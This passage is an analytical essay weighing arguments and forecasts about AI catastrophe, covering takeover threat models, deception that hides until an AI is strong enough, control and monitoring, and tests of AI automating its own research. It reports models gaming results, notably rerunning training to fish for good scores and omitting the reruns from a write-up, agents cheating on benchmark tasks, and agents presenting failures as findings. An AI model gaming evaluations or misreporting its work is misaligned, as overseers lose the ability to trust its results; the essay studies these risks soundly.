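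Disagreements about individual steps also multiply. The pessimist thinks each safeguard is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so after four safeguards their estimates differ by a factor of 6,561. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, discusses how multiplication affects one person's uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks each of three steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 per cent, and treats the steps as independent. The average total is 12.5 per cent, but there is an even chance that the true total is below 1 per cent. The average is higher because it includes a one in eight chance of a very dangerous world, where the total is 73 per cent. Bates's own best estimate is 1.6 per cent. His point helps in judging which world we probably live in, but someone deciding how much to spend on safety should still use the average.

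### Katja Grace's objections

Multiplying the probabilities does not make the individual estimates any better supported. In 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed gaps in that support, using a simpler argument with three steps: superhuman AI will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad for us, and AI will be able to impose them. She stressed that someone might be able to fill the gaps.

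Grace's first objection is that "pursuing goals" can mean two different things. An ideal maximiser, which always does whatever best serves its goal, has a reason to seek control of nearly everything. But a system can reliably bring about a result without being a maximiser. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It keeps the house tidy but never looks for new ways to do so, such as buying mines to get more cleaning equipment. Businesses want AI that gets things done, but it isn't clear that this will push them towards maximisers. If she is right, Carlsmith's second and third figures should be lower. The best reply is that a robot with fixed rules can't cope with a chair left in the hallway, and companies will pay for one that can.

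She also doubts that AI's goals must be far from ours. Image generators learn to draw convincing human faces even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a face look right, so AI might learn human values about as well. This is more encouraging about what AI can learn than about what it will do, because a system may understand human values without acting on them.

Grace objects to the last link because intelligence alone may not bring control. People gained power over other species largely by cooperating and building on what earlier generations had learned. Carlsmith concedes something similar about the usual comparison with apes, noting that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Grace also argues that many goals give little reason to seize the world. She would like some good romance, for example, but doubts that taking over the universe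 is the best way to find it.

Her most memorable argument is that the case for AI catastrophe, if sound as it stands, would seem to show that corporations should already have destroyed us. Corporations can do far more than any individual, pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and seek power. Readers answered that a corporation consists of people, who can refuse to take part, pursue their own interests or tell a journalist, whereas copies of one AI might do none of these things and could think much faster. These differences are real, but they mean that the case for catastrophe depends on AI systems coordinating better than human organisations do, an assumption missing from most of its short versions.

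If Grace's objections persuaded someone to halve three of Carlsmith's figures, his original total would fall from 5.1 to 0.6 per cent.

### What specialists and superforecasters expect

The latest large comparison of the two groups on extinction itself is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 and 2.1 per cent. Both groups therefore seemed to think that most such catastrophes would fall short of extinction.

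Months of discussion did little to reduce their disagreement, though one participant later said there was barely any arguing in their group. The organisers then tried again with 22 people, who spent eight weeks looking for the causes of their disagreement. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap.

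One way to choose between the groups is to compare their accuracy so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked their forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. But across all subjects the groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear connection with how dangerous they thought AI was.

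Nobody, therefore, has a record that would justify trusting their estimate of extinction. The superforecasters' poor results on AI are a good reason to discount their doubts about capability growth, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a capable system would kill everyone. The specialists are a self-selected group, because many people choose to work on AI risk after deciding that it is serious. Carlsmith says this of himself and his friends.

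Newer surveys cover catastrophes that fall short of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median probability of 10 per cent that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2 per cent if it is slow. Superforecasters in the same survey put the probability of AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70 per cent, slightly higher than the experts' 62 per cent.

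Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, as defined in their survey, by 2030, even with rapid progress. The two panels almost certainly meant different things by a catastrophe.

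Estimating each premise separately shows where people disagree. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises 80, 90 and 58 per cent, all higher than his estimates. Multiplied together, these give a 42 per cent chance that companies will be able to build powerful agents, will want to, and will find safe ones much harder to make, compared with 21 per cent using Carlsmith's estimates. For the last three premises, the superforecasters gave 25, 5 and 40 per cent, which multiply to 0.5 per cent, compared with his 25 per cent.

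Carlsmith points out that the last of these is partly a moral question, because it depends on how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently. In relative terms, he and the superforecasters differ most on the fifth premise, where his estimate of 40 per cent is eight times their 5 per cent. The superforecasters thought dangerous AI was more likely than Carlsmith did, but they expected people to contain it even if it did a trillion dollars of damage first.

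## AI as Normal Technology, and the claim that deployment slows every step

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a detailed case for expecting people to stay in control of AI. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the stages between an invention and its effects on the world, which critics accuse extinction scenarios of skipping. A "normal" technology, as they use the term, can still have large effects. Electricity and the internet count as normal because they changed society over decades, while people and institutions adapted.

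### Four stages and their speed limits

In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build applications with it, and people and firms then decide whether to adopt them. The last stage is diffusion, in which use of the technology spreads more widely, and this may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only the first stage.

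Applications take time because developers can learn some things only from real use. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop: better driving let companies test in harder conditions and collect better data. But that loop took more than twenty years, because a car that is still learning can kill someone. In many firms the necessary knowledge isn't written down, so an AI might have to learn it separately in each one.

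Concern about safety slows adoption. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. More complicated models can fail in ways that their testers don't anticipate. The American company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from its treatment.

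Diffusion also has to wait for organisations to change, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory typically had one big engine turning a long overhead shaft, with belts carrying power from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor, kept the shaft and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the production line, which also required new buildings, new jobs and new training. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

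### What happens to early failures

These stages strengthen the steam train objection because they explain why people would fix dangerous systems along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot tried to steal them, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with a factory. A system has to do well at unimportant tasks before an organisation gives it important ones. Companies that skip this step can suffer for it, as the self-driving car company Cruise did. It put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its permit for driverless cars in California, and later closed.

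The sepsis tool supports this argument less well than it seems to, because hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when outside researchers published its failure rate in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that social media went differently from cars. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Early failures get corrected when people can see the harm and trace it to a product.

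An AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would leave nothing to trace before then. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", which developers can address by testing for it throughout development and use. They point out that defenders can inspect a deceptive system's internals and use other AI to help. These are real advantages, but they don't show that the problem is easy, and early failures in ordinary products provide little evidence about it.

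### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think that arguments about superintelligence should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as one more such tool, so they think AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI.

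"AI as Normal Technology" divides the route to catastrophe into two steps. First, AI gains power as it becomes more capable, and then that power leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, hoping that a powerful system will at least have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to keep capable systems from gaining much power.

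"AI as Normal Technology" takes most of its methods for controlling AI from existing fields. In computer security, for example, a program gets access only to what it needs for its task. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall too fast. Regulators added new ones after the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. For failures that get past such controls, the paper recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage. It also recommends giving defenders wide access to powerful AI, but acknowledges that this could make a superintelligence harder to control if one arrived.

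Of the five steps, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about deployment and access. It depends on people continuing to withhold power from AI. They expect market forces to encourage this, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people to give AI more power once it works well enough. Experience with unreliable systems can't show who is right.

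### The AI Futures Project's reply

Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply first disputes the claim that AI will spread slowly. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. While hospitals deliberated about sepsis tools, doctors started asking ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. It also describes how X, the social network, released an update to its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". After X briefly took Grok down, people went back to asking it factual questions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a system must behave well in small matters before it gets a large audience.

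The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because much of it is secret and it needs a separate analysis. That is a large omission in an argument about whether AI will get dangerous powers.

On speed limits, the reply points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars needed two decades because existing AI learns much less from each example than people do, and that nothing prevents this from improving. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles wasn't sure the comparison was fair. Learners steer slightly left to begin a right turn without being told to, so evolution may have supplied much of the skill. Nobody knows how far AI can close the gap with human learning. Even an AI that learned as quickly as a teenager would have to wait for some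 results. If a drug causes harm only after five years, finding this out by experiment takes five years.

The two sides also disagree about whether "superintelligence" means anything. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can rank minds on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project answers with a spoof paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size has many dimensions too, and a long thin snake is hard to rank against a person, but a jumbo jet is obviously bigger than both. This is a good reply to the claim that the word is meaningless, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a mind that far exceeds ours.

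Narayanan and Kapoor also make a testable prediction. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think human performance is already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project compares this to seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. The comparison reverses the steam train objection, since critics can also err by assuming that progress has already reached its limit.

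Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They said they had never claimed that human biology sets the limit, since people forecast better when they have better polls and better tools, including AI. They had claimed that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward huge amounts of computation. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, offers a partial test. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's limit, but also with AI being on its way to surpassing human forecasters.

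The last main disagreement is over control. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and restricted access can work on systems of roughly human ability, and that they would buy time. It expects them to fail against much smarter systems, and quotes a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password protects you from ordinary criminals, but nothing protects you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. Alignment is the equivalent for AI, and it is still needed when AIs are used as guards, because the guards could be misaligned too.

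Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, because they don't propose to restrain a machine that already far surpasses everyone. They think AI can't get that far ahead without first being used in the world for a long time, during which people would decide how much power to give it.

In November 2025 both groups signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that narrowed the dispute to this point. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until it can do virtually everything top humans can do, and that if people developed and deployed such a system within ten years, things "would not be normal at all". Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could build one in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the world. The three signatories from *AI 2027* thought automated AI research would probably produce one within the decade.

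### Adoption and output in 2026

AI companies can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but AI as Normal Technology argues that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but the newsletter points out that they often used it for tasks such as typing up dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

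AI was still spreading gradually in 2026. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey results reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* in December. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16 per cent said they used it daily. So about 70 per cent of those who use AI at work don't use it every day. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, AI is more widely used than electric motors were 17 years after Edison's power station, but the economy is still far from running on it.

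Meanwhile, capabilities have grown quickly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes getting the same task right every time and failing without lasting damage, rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that methods would progress rapidly while work changed gradually.

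Averages for the whole economy are a weak test of the AI Futures Project's argument, which is about the fastest adopters. The Census figure is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms, so programming is a better test. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

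Narayanan offers an explanation for gaps like this. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it, and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. A formula that engineers call Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If AI does a fraction p of the work s times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

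1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

An increase of 180 per cent means that s is 2.8. With p at one third, the formula gives 1.27, or 27 per cent more output, which is close to the 30 per cent in the study. The match is partly luck, because the number of code changes isn't the same as speed and 180 per cent is the top of a range. But the calculation shows how a very large gain in coding can become a modest gain in software, since even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 50 per cent.

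### When the dangerous steps happen inside a company

An AI company can use its own latest model without having to persuade a hospital or retrain a factory. It employs AI experts and works under little regulation, so the AI Futures Project thinks that barriers to diffusion hardly apply there. In Amdahl's law, p would then be the share of AI research that AI can do, and the overall speed-up depends heavily on the last few per cent. If AI did its share 100 times as fast, the research as a whole would go about 9 times as fast with p at 90 per cent, 50 times at 99 per cent, and 100 times at 100 per cent.

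Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original essay that the speed of progress in methods was "not directly relevant to the question of impacts", because benefits and harms come from deployment. They added in their newsletter that better design can't remove bottlenecks outside the laboratory, such as medical trials, so self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

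Since then they have given the possibility much more weight. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan still expects people to keep the parts of research that nobody can specify as a task, and says that neither an intelligence explosion nor superintelligence is close. He thinks this human bottleneck is good for safety because it lets people check what the AI is doing. People could lose control if self-improvement were fully automated, and he thinks regulating that may be better than limiting computing power. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation whose first question is how to measure progress towards fully automated self-improvement.

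Slow diffusion gives less protection at some steps than at others:

| Step | Could it happen inside an AI company? | What slow diffusion would still hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | Yes, as far as computers and experiments on them are enough | Skills that AI can learn only from patients, customers or factories |
| Harmful aims | Yes, because training happens there | Very little |
| Deployment and access | Partly, since a company can let AI run its research and computers | Control of armies, laboratories and power stations |
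| Failure to stop the system | Partly, if only employees know about the problem | The AI's spread into places where switching it off would be costly |
| Killing everyone | No | The weapons, robots and supply chains it would need |

The protection at the last step is also weaker than Narayanan's examples suggest. He notes that trials of a new medical treatment often take 10 to 15 years, but much of that time is meant to protect patients, and an AI that wanted to harm people wouldn't apply for approval. Physical limits would slow even an AI that ignored safety rules, because building a million robots takes materials and factories.

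A superintelligence might overcome some of the remaining barriers by persuading officials to remove them, as the AI Futures Project expects. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion doesn't rule this out, since it covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. An official who approves a robot factory for the jobs and tax revenue it is expected to bring may believe that everyone gains, as the officials in *AI 2027* do.

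Correcting early failures also requires someone to know about them. Both groups agreed in the joint statement that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and information about capabilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly. At present, AI companies largely decide what outsiders learn. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on how far AI had accelerated the company's progress, then redacted the evidence METR found most useful on the grounds that it might help competitors.

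## Tests of whether AI can speed up its own development

The steam train objection is strongest against claims about capability growth, because critics want to know how present systems would become far more capable than people. The usual answer is recursive self-improvement, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

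The conclusion doesn't follow without a further assumption about the size of each improvement. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the second manages 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good also began with a machine that already surpassed everyone, which is what the critics want explained.

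### Harder ideas and slow components

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI may come close to human intelligence but disputes the growth that Good expected afterwards. He thinks a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that rapid growth in the past is a poor guide to future growth. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

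Thorstad mainly argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in America, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on the work. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problems that remain rather than from the researchers.

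He also expects bottlenecks, because Amdahl's law applies to the parts of an algorithm as well as to the parts of a job.

Thorstad is right that returns diminish, and many people who expect an explosion build this into their models. They disagree with him about how quickly the returns diminish. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far. Let S be the quality of the software, counted so that doubling S is like having twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose that

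S = E^r

and that AI now does all the research, so the effort added each month is proportional to S. Doubling S requires E to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the researchers are twice as productive, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months and nobody added any chips.

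| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 15 months |

The lowest and highest rows come from an estimate published in 2025 by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, who gave r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and more than 1 for image recognition. The estimates are rough because nobody knows exactly how much effort went into past improvements, and because r may fall as software approaches its limits. The model is useful for showing that r matters, but we know r too poorly to tell from the model whether to expect an explosion.

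Diminishing returns alone don't prove Thorstad right, as his own example of chips shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while yearly research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. If cumulative effort grew as fast as yearly effort, r for chips was about 5, well above the threshold, even though research productivity fell the whole time. But chips did not design their successors, and each generation had to wait for new factories.

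Bottlenecks raise the threshold. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, so doubling AI labour may not double useful research. If doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by 2^a, where a is less than 1, progress speeds up only when r is greater than 1/a. If a were one half, r would have to be above 2. With an r of 1.2, each doubling would then take 26 per cent longer than the last.

Forethought also makes a case for rapid acceleration that relies less on r. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that each year human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent, while AI's capacity for mental work grows about 25-fold. More chips contribute a factor of 2.5, and running models more efficiently contributes a factor of 10. If the two kinds of effort were equal and both trends held, total effort would be about 13 times as large a year later. Forethought concludes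 that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, with slower progress in fields that depend on expensive or lengthy experiments.

That enormous increase in effort might not bring an equal increase in discoveries. By Thorstad's figures, spending 13 times as much in the 2000s would still have produced fewer drugs than the original amount did in the 1950s. A second year of 25-fold growth would make up for even that decline in productivity, if the trend lasted that long. The argument also starts from AI that already matches human researchers, so it leaves open how far present systems are from doing so.

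### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of that distance. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to its results, which one can write as

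P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts the horizon of leading models at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. By early 2026 it was about 12 hours. METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra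 can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

This was faster than many people expected. The forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had been a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. If the latest doubling time held, the horizon would take about 20 months to grow from a working week to a working year, which it would reach in the summer of 2028.

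The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is less clear that every doubling is equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

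The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent has to look at a screen and use a computer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Even in programming, METR compares agents with people new to a project, such as freelancers, and uses tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Agents also cheat, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

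For the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one that asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that can do a week of programming may still be unable to choose what to program, and a time horizon of a working year wouldn't necessarily change that.

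### The faster pace at Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI actually contributes to research, since time horizons measure only what it could contribute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a roughly twofold speed-up. Although Anthropic redacted parts of the report, this is the best direct evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

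METR's estimate uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When models from all developers are included, the figure is 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

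*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic had told investors only that it might cross the threshold imminently. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. FutureSearch notes that Google, by contrast, lists both of its thresholds for automated AI research as not reached in the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

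The measurements don't show that the speedup will compound. In the model above, the pace of progress depends on the ratio of new research effort to all the effort so far. If AI suddenly doubles the new effort, the pace doubles whatever r is. If r is 0.8, progress would then slow again unless people kept adding chips or handing over more of the work to AI. One would therefore expect the pace to double while AI takes over research, whether or not an explosion follows.

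Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. After METR's findings, Davidson expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. The first link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. On the second, a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of chips would stop extra labour from helping much. A shortage could still slow progress later, which Davidson considers the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument.

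### Whole research projects

A company can speed up its research with AI while people still choose the projects and judge the results. Good's argument depends on AI doing both of those jobs as well, and in 2026 two groups tested whether it can.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI. Human researchers had recently invented a way for a language model to learn from its own mistakes, and neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing it. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours on specialised chips, without internet access, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent ignoring how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

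Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the good scores. This can raise the reported score even if the method is useless. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.9 points above the true value. The models' notes showed that they knew this, and Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning training "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns. Anyone who used these models for research would have to check everything they produced, which would use up some of the time they saved.

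Newer models did better, but their training data already included the human method. Even so, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 couldn't fully match it, so making an idea work is difficult as well as coming up with it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a looser task. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the results as if they were submissions to a leading conference. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

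Most of the agents' mistakes were errors of judgement. They tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and then presented the failures as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same problems.

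Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan helped run the study, and its result fits their view that people will remain necessary. But the faults were obvious enough that different graders would probably have rejected the papers too. A more important limitation is that these models are already several months old, in a year when the time horizon was doubling every few months.

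### Proofs that a computer can check

In the same autumn, AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

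Four days later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. As Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. The method taught in schools takes n³ steps, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37.

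This may not be a direct case of AI speeding itself up, even though AI models spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication. The exponent describes how the work grows as the tables become enormous, and it leaves out a constant factor. The previous record-holding methods had such a large constant factor that nobody used them in practice.

Differences in how work is checked help reconcile the achievements with the failures in AI research. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With a perfect checker, 5,000 attempts give it a better than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one solution known to be correct. If the checker wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad solutions, it will accept about 50 bad ones along with about 5 good ones, so only about one accepted solution in eleven is right. Lean is close to a perfect checker, but a small training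 experiment is a poor one, and in Epoch AI's test the models mistook lucky results for progress or passed them off as progress.

Checking also matters during training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming because a computer can score the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Alpöge and Claude didn't have to choose their question, because mathematicians had considered it worth answering for more than a century.

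There are also good reasons to expect some of this success to carry over. Much of AI research has a score, such as how quickly a model trains, and Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving such a score. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a piece of code for predicting protein structures run more than 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. Experts said its strategy was like theirs "but executed better". By contrast, in a contest to train a small language model quickly, human researchers cut the time by 21 per cent with a deeper idea. Many small improvements that a computer can check may add up to rapid progress, until the remaining improvements require a new idea.

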